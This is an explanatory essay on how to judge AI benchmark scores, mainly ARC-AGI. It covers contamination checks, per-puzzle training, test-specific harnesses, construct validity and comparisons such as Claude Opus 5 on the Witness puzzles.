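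The Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what a customer can get from GPT-6 Astra, since customers can use those settings. To compare it with another company's model, a tester should either run both on the Standard harness or give each its own best general settings. Comparing 99.9% for one model with a Standard result for another would be meaningless.

### What a report of a score must state

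ARC Prize runs its own verification partly because companies' self-reported scores use different task sets and prompts. A usable report of GPT-6 Astra's best result would read: "GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort, scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games under the scoring rules of April 14, 2026, with the Provider Adapter harness, for $18,817, in a test by ARC Prize." Omitting the set of games made 38.3% look comparable with 30.2%, and omitting the harness hides a difference of 37 points.

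The report should also give the number of runs, so that readers can judge whether a gap of a point or two is meaningful, and the share of levels completed, so that they can tell whether a system was slow or got stuck. For the human comparison, it should include the number of people who tried each task, the number who succeeded, and the average person's score under the same formula. OpenAI estimates that average at about 48% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and this figure should appear beside the model's score instead of "humans: 100%".

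## Detecting answers that were prepared in advance

Even a complete report of a score doesn't show how much of the work the developers did before the test. In the ARC competitions, developers have written operations by hand, generated practice puzzles and built harnesses around particular tasks. Anyone who reads the code can easily see some of this preparation, but other parts are almost impossible to detect from outside.

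### Operations written by hand

Hand-written operations, like those the 2020 winner searched through, are the easiest preparation to detect, because anyone with the program can read them. A programmer who writes a function that picks out the largest object, for example, has supplied part of the answer to many tasks.

A newer program of this type, AlexNot, does much better. Case and Danger (2026) describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It uses no neural network. It combines small operations into programs, keeps and varies the best ones, and uses pattern-matchers based on core knowledge to choose what to try. It is also biased toward short programs, which helps rule out long ones that just store the three example outputs. Those would fit the examples perfectly but would not predict the output for the next grid.

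AlexNot scored 13.33% (16 out of 120) on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. The 2020 winner's program scored 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, but it was tested on hidden puzzles, whereas Case and Danger could study the public ones while they worked on AlexNot.

They also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the system that won in 2025, and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. They take this as a sign that the two approaches together beat either alone, but the result may be luck. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, ran NVARC's released model on the semi-private puzzles and got an average of 28.96%. Scores from repeated runs of identical set-ups had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so 31.53% is only 1.3 standard deviations above NVARC's average alone.

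### Training on the puzzle itself

During the 2024 competition, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). The team with 55.5% didn't publish its code, so the top prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

The ARChitects started with a language model and trained it to write grids as text. When given a test puzzle, their system trained the model again on that puzzle's solved examples. A common way to do this is to hide one example's output, have the model predict it from the other examples, adjust the model's weights to reduce the error, and repeat with each example and with rotated or recoloured copies.

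The system then built candidate answers piece by piece and dropped any whose probability fell below a cut-off. Finally, it rotated and reflected the puzzle and chose the candidate that kept a high probability in every version, because a wrong answer that looks plausible in one version often looks less plausible in another.

A tester can measure how much a system learns from extra training on a puzzle's examples by running it again without that training. The drop in score is the training's contribution. The remaining score comes from abilities the model already had and what it can work out by reading the examples. This separation is imperfect because developers may have prepared the model so that the extra training would work well.

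### Practice puzzles by the million

NVARC used the ARChitects' design with far more training data. Its model, which had at most 4 billion parameters, was trained on 3.26 million samples, including synthetic puzzles and altered copies. NVARC won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new model of their own.

Developers can generate puzzles with re-arc, a published tool that has a small generator for each public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle. Each generator can produce any number of new grids that follow that puzzle's rule. Another project, BARC, uses a language model to write new generators, so the rules change as well as the grids.

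More practice doesn't always help, though. Nguyen and Trinh built 12,000 new rules and 95,993 puzzles from them. They rejected any rule that behaved like one they already had, and any puzzle that one of 12 crude solvers could solve, such as one that just copies an example's output. Further training NVARC's model on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised its average score from 28.96 to 31.72. No version trained on the synthetic puzzles scored higher.

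The model had already practised on millions of puzzles, so perhaps it had little left to gain. The new puzzles were also rather unlike ARC's. Their output grid had the same shape as the input in 10.2% of examples, compared with 69.8% in the public evaluation set. Either way, having a lot of practice material is weak evidence that practice produced the score. A tester needs to compare the system with and without that material.

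### What the commercial models had seen

Competition entrants have to publish their code, but AI companies rarely disclose what their models trained on. OpenAI made a partial exception for o3. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that a preview version had scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training set. Chollet had published that set for training, so this broke no rule, but the preview had already been trained on puzzles in the same format.

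Measuring how much the o3 preview gained from having seen the public puzzles would require comparing it with a copy trained without them, which only OpenAI could have made. The o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, but the drop from the preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 to 3% doesn't isolate that gain. The released o3 was a different model and used much less computing power, and ARC-AGI-2 is harder for every kind of system.

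With other models, investigators depend on accidental clues in the output. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of digits and never mentioned ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC uses for those digits. A model that assigned ARC's ten colours to digits at random would get both right about once in 90 tries, so Gemini had almost certainly learned ARC's colour code.

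But a model could know the colour code from reading a few web pages about ARC. A tester could find out more by replacing the digits with arbitrary letters, reassigned for every puzzle, and checking whether the score fell.

### Harnesses built around a test

Developers can also put their preparation into the harness without changing the model. Chollet and colleagues report that a company called Poetiq did this at the end of 2025, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

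The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how Poetiq's harness has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, has the model fix any errors it finds, then combines several independent runs. Poetiq conceded that this solver was specialised for ARC but said the larger system behind it was designed for general use.

Some of the harness's method would carry over to other work. On any task with solved examples, a system can check a candidate rule before using it, as a programmer checks code against test cases. But the harness's developers knew that ARC rules can be written as short programs and that the examples are always correct. A system facing a new kind of problem would have to discover such facts itself.

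In the clearest case, Claude Opus 4.6 used the same hand-made harness on two games and scored 97.1% on a variant of the ARC-AGI-3 game TR87 but 0% on BP35. Because the model was the same in both games, the 97.1% must have come from the harness or from how well the harness matched that game. A tester who saw only one of the scores could not have learned this, and one who averaged them would have got 48.6% and concluded that the system was fairly good at new games.

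The same test should apply to larger claims. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its agent system, AVO, had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%, and described the system as general-purpose. The 30% matches Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games. A score of 100% means much less on the public games, because the foundation's own replay software gets 100% there without any model. To support its claim, NVIDIA would need to show results on hidden games and on tasks outside ARC.

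### The prize-winning score of 2026

On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen's team had won the grand prize for ARC-AGI-2, which required a score of 85% on the private puzzles. Chen worked with the Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit research project in Austria. OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the winners' own press release, gives her score as 91.25%, or 109.5 of 120 puzzles. The half is possible because a puzzle can have two test grids, and a system gets partial credit for solving one.

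| Year | Leading entry | Main method | Score on hidden puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | Search through hand-written operations | About 20% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| 2024 | The ARChitects | Training on each test puzzle | 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| 2025 | NVARC | Synthetic puzzles and training on each test puzzle | 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| 2026 | Chen and the Fields Model Initiative | Open-source AI without internet access | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 |

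Four teams passed 85%, so a single lucky run can't explain the result. ARC Prize's rules also exclude some kinds of preparation. Entrants have no internet access during the test, so their systems can't call GPT or Claude. Entrants must also publish their code before they receive their official private scores, which lets outsiders look for hand-written solutions.

The press release says that the system inferred each puzzle's rule from a few examples, and it refers readers to a separate paper for the method. That description would fit nearly every entry in the table. The release doesn't say how much the model had practiced on similar puzzles, which determines how far 91.25% reflects learning.

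Another entry from the same competition gives some idea of where points came from in 2026. Nguyen and Trinh didn't win, but they reported 189 runs on the semi-private puzzles. They tried Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model with 27 billion parameters. ARC Prize had measured its score at 42.4% on the semi-private set, at the highest reasoning effort and without the competition's twelve-hour limit. This ordinary open model, with no special ARC training by the entrants, was already well ahead of the 2025 winner, though the test conditions differed.

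Within the time limit, Nguyen and Trinh raised this model's score from 26.81 to 44.03. They fine-tuned it on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but most of the gain came from using the twelve hours better. For instance, they gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any a second. They also had the model write a program after each answer and checked the program against the examples. When they used a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, limited memory restricted how much work the system could do at once. They removed many of the model's parts to free memory and gave it a tool for checking programs, and it reached 56.67, their best score.

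So a score can rise by 17 points mostly through scheduling and checking, rather than faster learning or stored answers. Chollet and colleagues expected something like this in January 2026, when they wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to the accuracy the grand prize required, but that closing the efficiency gap still needed new scientific ideas. The winning entry stayed within the competition's computing limits, which counts against their claim about efficiency, unless the winners' paper contains a new scientific idea or the better open models count as one.

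Better open models could also come already trained on puzzles like those in the test. ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles had been available for well over a year when the competition closed, and a company that releases a model's weights doesn't have to release its training data. An entrant can follow every rule and still use a model that someone else has trained on such puzzles.

The ARC-AGI-3 competition is less affected by this, because its games are newer and the hidden ones differ more from the public ones. Chen and the Fields Model Initiative came second out of 4,923 teams, 1.40 percentage points behind the winner and 11.86 ahead of NVIDIA's team, NVARC3. The press release gives these gaps but not the scores. Entrants had to use open models on fixed hardware, so the results don't belong in the same ranking as GPT-6 Astra's.

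Banwait reports that his first systems in that competition did very poorly, scoring between 0.00 and 0.27 on the hidden games and repeatedly resetting the game without finding a goal. To judge his final system, he compared it with the Duck, the Tufa Labs harness that won the first of ARC Prize's mid-competition milestone prizes, running both with the same model weights on the same kind of chip. This is a good way to compare harnesses because neither the model's training nor the hardware can explain a difference.

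### Comparing public and hidden scores

Evaluators usually check for preparation by comparing a system's score on public tasks with its score on hidden ones. If developers stored answers or adjusted the system to the public tasks, its score on the hidden tasks should be lower.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports 76.11% on the public puzzles and 72.9% on the semi-private ones for the same solver. The small gap is only weak evidence that the solver didn't benefit from answers prepared in advance, because each set has only 120 puzzles. At scores near 75%, chance alone gives each figure a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 5.6 points. A tester could be fairly confident that a gap was real only if it reached about 11 points, so a developer who had gained 5 points from the public set would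 probably escape notice. The runs also cost $19.69 and $38.99 per task, so the settings probably differed.

This check works only if the two sets are equally hard. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports about 17% on ARC-AGI-2 for the same design, but ARC-AGI-2 is harder, so the drop alone doesn't show whether, or how much, the model overfit to the older puzzles.

A worse problem is that practice on the format raises both scores together, so the comparison may show no gap. ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two tests, whose public and private sets were too similar to reveal such practice.

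Repeated scoring also leaks information about hidden tasks, as it did in the early ARC competitions. After 189 runs, a team has had many chances to choose whatever works on those particular 120 puzzles.

Picking the best run inflates a score even if the system stays the same. Nguyen and Trinh ran their best NVARC set-up five times and got an average of 33.06 and a maximum of 34.86. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.94, the best of 20 runs of the same set-up will be about 3.6 points above the average, so a team that reported only that run would appear to have made progress.

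The competition reduces this problem by showing teams their scores on the semi-private puzzles but judging them on the private ones. In 2025, NVARC reported 27.64% on hidden puzzles, presumably the semi-private set, but scored 24.03% on the private set that decided the prize. Overfitting would lower the private score, but the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

### Writing a twin of an old test

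If a test has no hidden set, a tester can write new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a test of school word problems that had been public since 2021. Their version, GSM1k, has about 1,200 new problems, which people wrote without help from language models.

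Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new twin test than on the original, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. The models whose scores fell most also tended to give a higher probability to the exact text of the old questions, which suggests partial memorisation. Most of those models could still solve the majority of the new problems, so memorisation accounted for only part of their original scores.

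A twin test, made of new questions meant to match the originals in type and difficulty, detects memory of particular questions. It can't detect practice on that type of question, because school word problems are just as familiar whether somebody wrote them in 2021 or 2024. Its questions also stop being new once people use them. Matching the difficulty is harder still, and on ARC a small mismatch could easily create a gap of several points between scores on the two tests.

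### Changing the surface of a question

Editing an old question takes less work than writing a new one. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

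GSM-Symbolic also tested models on math problems with irrelevant remarks added. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five. Adding such remarks lowered scores by as much as 65%.

A result like that shows fragile reasoning, which is a different fault from having seen the answers. The irrelevant detail about the kiwis could mislead a model that had never encountered GSM8K, or a hurried schoolchild. Changing only names and numbers is a better check for memorisation, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a tester has to keep them in a similar range.

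Editing a test's tasks is a useful check for prepared answers only if the developers didn't anticipate the edit. On ARC, the obvious edits are to rotate or recolour the grids. These would defeat an exact lookup table but would hardly affect the scores of the 2024 and 2025 winners, whose developers had trained them on rotated and recoloured copies.

### Dating the questions and searching the data

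A question written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to programming-contest problems, which it collects along with their publication dates. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems published after September 2023, about when its training data ended. A sudden drop at that point is better evidence that the model had seen the older problems than a low score on recent ones, because problems might be getting harder over time.

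Testing a model on problems published after its training cut-off rules out only exact copies in its training data. Contest authors reuse ideas, so a new problem may be an old one with a new story. Similarly, a new ARC puzzle may use an old rule. The cut-off date can also be unreliable, because companies update models after release without always saying what they added, and a model that can search the web can find material published after the cut-off.

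If the training data is available, a tester can search it for the test items. Nguyen and Trinh compared their synthetic puzzles with 19,721 known ones, accounting for rotation, reflection and recolouring, and found no match. This careful search would still miss a practice puzzle that used the same rule on different grids, which is the kind of overlap that matters in a test of rule-finding.

These checks can expose preparation but can't rule it out, so they are more useful for rejecting a claim than for confirming one. A system may pass them all because its developers prepared it more thoroughly.

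### SWE-bench Verified, where practice is allowed

SWE-bench Verified tests a much narrower ability. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A system receives the code and a description of the problem, and must write a fix that passes a set of automatic tests. The projects and the original programmers' fixes are public.

OpenAI helped create this version of the test in 2024 and stopped supporting it in February 2026. In an audit published that month, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

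The two faults make each other worse. Suppose the automatic tests call a function by a name that isn't in the problem description. A capable programmer who hasn't seen the original fix will choose another name and fail, while a model that has memorized the fix will pass. Success on such a problem is better evidence of memory than of skill. As models solve the sound problems, the differences between top models depend increasingly on the faulty ones.

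What counts as preparing answers in advance depends on what the test measures. SWE-bench Verified measures skill at repairing software, so a company that trains its model on a million other repairs is improving that skill, and only knowledge of the test's 500 fixes is cheating. ARC is supposed to measure how well a system handles a type of problem it hasn't practised, so training on a million similar puzzles damages the measurement even if none of them is on the test. A new set of secret problems would therefore fix much of what is wrong with SWE-bench Verified, but ARC needs new kinds of problem.

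Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models by an index of several tests, has responded to contamination by moving a reported 60% of its questions to private sets. This is a sensible fix for an index made up mostly of skill tests. It prevents the questions from being copied off the web, although companies still receive them when their models are tested through their own servers.

### Practice that a system makes for itself

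Suppose a system receives a puzzle it has never seen, makes a thousand variants, trains on them for ten minutes and then answers correctly. People who think practice invalidates a learning test will call this cheating. The 2024 and 2025 ARC winners both worked roughly this way, so whether it is cheating affects how to interpret a good part of ARC's history.

Chollet objected to practice because developers could supply unlimited examples, with correct answers, from a generator that already contained the rule. The system here has no such generator, only the three or so solved examples that every test-taker gets. It can make another valid puzzle by rotating all the grids together, but this adds no evidence about the rule. Chollet's formula counts only relevant new information as experience, so a thousand rotated copies should add almost none.

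People do much the same. A pianist learning an unfamiliar piece repeats the difficult bars slowly, one hand at a time, and nobody takes this as evidence that the pianist already knew the piece.

A person doesn't need a thousand copies, which is a reason to record how much computing the system used. But needing that many is a sign that the system learns slowly, not that its learning was faked.

A better objection is that the developers, rather than the system, supplied the knowledge that a rotated puzzle is still a puzzle. This is a prior, though a modest one that a person would also bring. The objection gets stronger as developers build more rules into the program that generates the variants. Suppose it has 10,000 rules in ARC's style. Given a new puzzle, the system picks the 50 rules that resemble it most, produces examples of each and trains the model on them. All the training happens after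 the puzzle arrives, but the developers supplied most of the answer beforehand. This is Chollet's table of similar cases, except that the system fills in the entries on demand. So training after the puzzle arrives doesn't show that the answer wasn't prepared in advance.

SOAR lies between these two. Chollet and colleagues describe it as a system that fine-tunes a language model on its own search for solutions. Practice material made this way can be richer than what rotation produces, and it doesn't require a stock of ready-made rules. A program that fails on one puzzle is still a correct solution to another, the one whose outputs it produces, so failed attempts can become practice with known answers. However, the material depends on what the system tries, which in turn depends on a language model that may have been trained on a great deal of text about ARC.

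A system that makes its own practice is learning to the extent that it also works out what to practise. To measure this, a tester can freeze the system and change the format to one where the developers' rotations don't apply, such as strings of letters or grids of hexagons. The tester then compares results with and without self-made practice in both the old and new formats. If practice helps in both, the system has a general way of learning. If it helps only with square coloured grids, the developers had already decided what was worth practising. The competition systems of 2024 and 2025 would probably fail this test, since their developers wrote the rotations and other alterations for ARC's grids.

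## Judging whether a high score shows general learning

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% measure how well it played 55 games. Most people who quote them want to claim more broadly that the model learns unfamiliar things quickly. Whether the scores support that claim depends on how the games relate to everything else a system might have to learn. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they can't observe intelligence directly either.

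### From a score to a claim

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. The maker of a new thermometer can check it against an old one, but nobody has a trusted instrument for anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking predictions that should hold if the test works. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, people's scores should rise before an exam. If they don't, there is a flaw in the questionnaire or in the theory of anxiety behind it.

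Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 may be good evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar grid games and poor evidence that it could learn to run a warehouse. Two common faults Messick described are leaving out part of the ability being tested and rewarding something unrelated to it, such as neat handwriting in a history exam.

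These ideas lead to four questions about a test of learning. Does the test cover the ability to learn? Do systems pass it for the intended reason? Do its results agree more with other tests of learning than with tests of other things? Does it predict how well a system learns outside the test?

ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-3 covers exploring, building a model of the game, setting goals, and planning, which is a fair list for learning by trial. ARC Prize also concedes that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals, and deterministic rules. Because the rules are deterministic, a player never has to learn from noisy evidence, where the same action sometimes gives different results. The games also don't test whether a system still has a skill a month later, or whether it can learn from a teacher, as people do for much of what they know.

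Few makers of language-model tests examine their own work this closely. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About 35% compared the benchmark with others that measured something similar, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

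Only 16% of these benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for most of them a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than chance. The percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The review also found that about 12% of designers took all their questions from data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers. The problem is harder for ARC-AGI-3, because its designers would ideally draw tasks at random from everything a person can learn, and nobody has a list of those things.

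### Right answers from the wrong rule

Three solved examples usually fit more than one rule, so a system can get the right answer with a rule the designer didn't intend. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced ARC-style puzzles for studying this. It has ten puzzles, each with three test grids, for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Somebody who understands "inside" should be able to solve nearly all the puzzles about it, whereas a shortcut will probably work on only a few. The designers kept the puzzles easy for people, so a failure is better evidence that a system hasn't grasped the concept than that the puzzle is hard.

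In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their rule in words along with each answer. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 test grids, first as tables of numbers and then as pictures. They classified each rule by hand as the intended rule, an unintended rule that still fits the examples, or a wrong rule. For comparison, they used people's answers and rules from an earlier study.

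In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and one person described the rule in roughly those words. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by number of cells, break ties by colour code, and delete the first two. This fits every example by coincidence, but it produced the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude took the colour codes that appeared least often in the grid and returned the second smallest, which happened to be correct. The colour codes are arbitrary, so numbering the colours differently could have broken either rule.

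These are the results with a medium amount of reasoning and with permission to write and run code:

| Model | Correct answers, text | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct answers, pictures | Intended rule, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

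People saw the pictures and got 73.0% right, and about 7% of their correct answers relied on an unintended or wrong rule. On text, o3 scored slightly higher than people but relied much more on accidental features of the examples. On pictures, scores instead understated how often the models found the intended rule, because all three stated it more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid, for example. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, had already found that the version of GPT-4 that reads images did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version.

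The study also contains an example of Messick's irrelevant demand. Without code, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.2% on text. Its score rose to 72.5% when Beger and colleagues also accepted correct grids written in the wrong format, for instance with extra brackets.

The comparison with people (27% against 7%) is weaker than it looks. About 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify, and nobody had collected rules for their wrong answers. People also never saw the grids as numbers, and might have used shortcuts based on the numbers if they had. A model may not have used the rule it stated, although rule and answer matched in more than 90% of cases. The models date from 2025, and the study doesn't show how often current ones take such shortcuts.

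A more basic objection is that an unintended rule isn't a mistake if it fits all the examples. That seems right, but the rule may still fail on new cases. A test of learning should penalise a system for that failure, not for thinking differently from the designer, and a tester can look for such failures by adding more cases.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could apply a puzzle's rule reliably. It used 1,600 new ConceptARC-style puzzles, generated by a program and checked by hand, each with three solved examples and ten test grids. It covered only models whose weights are public. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A normal ARC puzzle has one or two test grids, so this model would often have received credit for a rule it couldn't apply reliably.

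Requiring all ten grids to be right is a strict standard, though. A solver who knew every rule but slipped on one grid in ten would get all ten right on only 35% of the puzzles (0.9¹⁰). Slips alone can't explain this result, because Qwen3.5-27B got only 63% of the individual grids right. But with a 63% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. So it had probably learned some rules fully and others only in part.

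The models' average score also fell, from 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles to 31% on the new ones. Mondorf and colleagues can't rule out that models had trained on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023. The new puzzles may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for instance, the solver has to draw the count as coloured stripes over the grid instead of as a separate bar.

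A tester can also keep a puzzle's rule but change what the model must do with it. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave five models the solved examples from 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and set five new tasks for each puzzle. The model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, create a pair of its own, repair a corrupted pair, and find an input that would produce a given output. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual format. The five models completed all five new tasks for between 21% and 58% of the puzzles, which was 25 to 52 percentage points below their usual scores.

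Part of that drop comes from requiring success on all five jobs, since a model that passed each job 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five on 59% of the puzzles. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning effort. On 50 new handmade puzzles, the models passed all five jobs only 1% to 8% of the time. However, the designers had only checked that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way. Without a human score on the five jobs, it's hard to say how much of the failure is specific to machines.

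When a model's weights are public, researchers can look inside it for signs that it represents a puzzle's underlying rule. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state just after it had read a puzzle's examples, and compared the states for different puzzles. The states for two puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, were more similar to each other than to the state for a puzzle with a different operation up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the same layer of the network, the figure for puzzles with the same concept, such as "inside and outside", was about 65%. The model therefore seems to represent something more abstract than the particular grids, although nobody has shown that it uses this representation to solve the puzzles.

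Low scores need the same scrutiny. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 ARC-AGI-3 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The models often mistook a new game for one they knew. GPT-5.5 thought that ls20, the maze with the changing key, might be the arcade game Breakout. In another game, Opus 4.7 noticed by its sixth move that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to aim before pouring. In these runs, at least, the low scores came partly from poor learning, not just from trouble reading the screen.

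### Agreement with other tests

Psychologists also compare tests with one another. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that two tests of the same ability should agree strongly, and more strongly than tests of different abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this standard to 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them and comparing how each benchmark ranked the models.

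Seventeen of the benchmarks tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. Benchmarks from different categories often ranked models as similarly as benchmarks from the same category. Users may therefore learn little from a benchmark labelled "reasoning" that they wouldn't learn from a knowledge benchmark. A shared format sometimes mattered more than a shared subject to how closely rankings agreed. One measure from BBQ, a test of social bias, produced rankings closer to those of the reasoning tests than to those of the other bias tests.

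Agreement with other tests is weak evidence that a new test measures learning. Large, well-trained models tend to do better at almost everything, so almost any demanding test will rank them in a similar order. *Lmgame Bench*, a set of video games for language models, compared the rankings of eight models on 20 benchmarks and found that its game scores correlated highly with mathematics and coding. The games may require the same reasoning as mathematics, or the eight models may only differ in overall strength. To show that a test measures learning, a designer needs it to agree with other learning tests in cases where those tests rank models differently from knowledge tests.

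### Claude Opus 5 and a second set of games

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, nearly four times the previous official record. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning, which helped the model explore and plan in unfamiliar games. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before. It also translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers hadn't seen a model do.

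But Opus 5 was also the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The company could have trained it on similar games, with or without meaning to target the test. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

Guanghan Ning had a private test, Witness, that could help decide between these explanations. The player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths count. When the game rejects a path, it highlights the cells that broke a rule. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but on one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning said one would expect this from training on the genre.

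Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the familiar puzzle didn't test novelty and that the unfamiliar one was only a single game. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it was far behind overall. Ning later said that Opus 5's gains on Witness were real and broad, but much smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3.

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) published fuller results in *Witness* in September, from five runs of each of 17 private games. They scored the runs with ARC-AGI-3's formula, using their own team members as the human reference. Each game has 20 levels, but the main score counts only the first five.

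| Model | ARC-AGI-3, hidden games | Witness, first 5 levels | Witness, all 20 levels | Complete Witness games, out of 85 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | About 20% | 36.4 | 8.3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.6 | 9.4 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (Standard harness) | 27.6 | 11.3 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 23.0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Far below Opus 5 | 22.8 | 1.8 | 0 |

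Opus 5's score is about a third higher than Opus 4.8's on the first five levels and five times as high on all 20. Whether the gain was "small" therefore depends largely on which levels count, and ARC-AGI-3 counts every level of a game. The argument for using only the first five is that they introduce the rules, while the later ones use larger grids and mainly test planning with rules the player already knows. If so, Opus 5 got somewhat better at discovering rules and much better at using them.

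Ning and colleagues also separated discovery from planning by telling models the rules. On eight public games, this raised Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8, so nearly all the points it had lost came from not knowing the rules. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, so it couldn't play well even when told the rules. Without this check, a tester might have blamed both low scores on slow learning.

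Another experiment suggests that the two explanations of Opus 5's gain are compatible. Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 practice games whose rules differ from those in the private test. Its score on the private test rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it gained an average of 4.1 points on four outside tests of discovery. Training on one kind of game can therefore improve performance on other tasks, at least a little. If Anthropic did train Opus 5 on puzzle games, some of its gain may still come from better reasoning.

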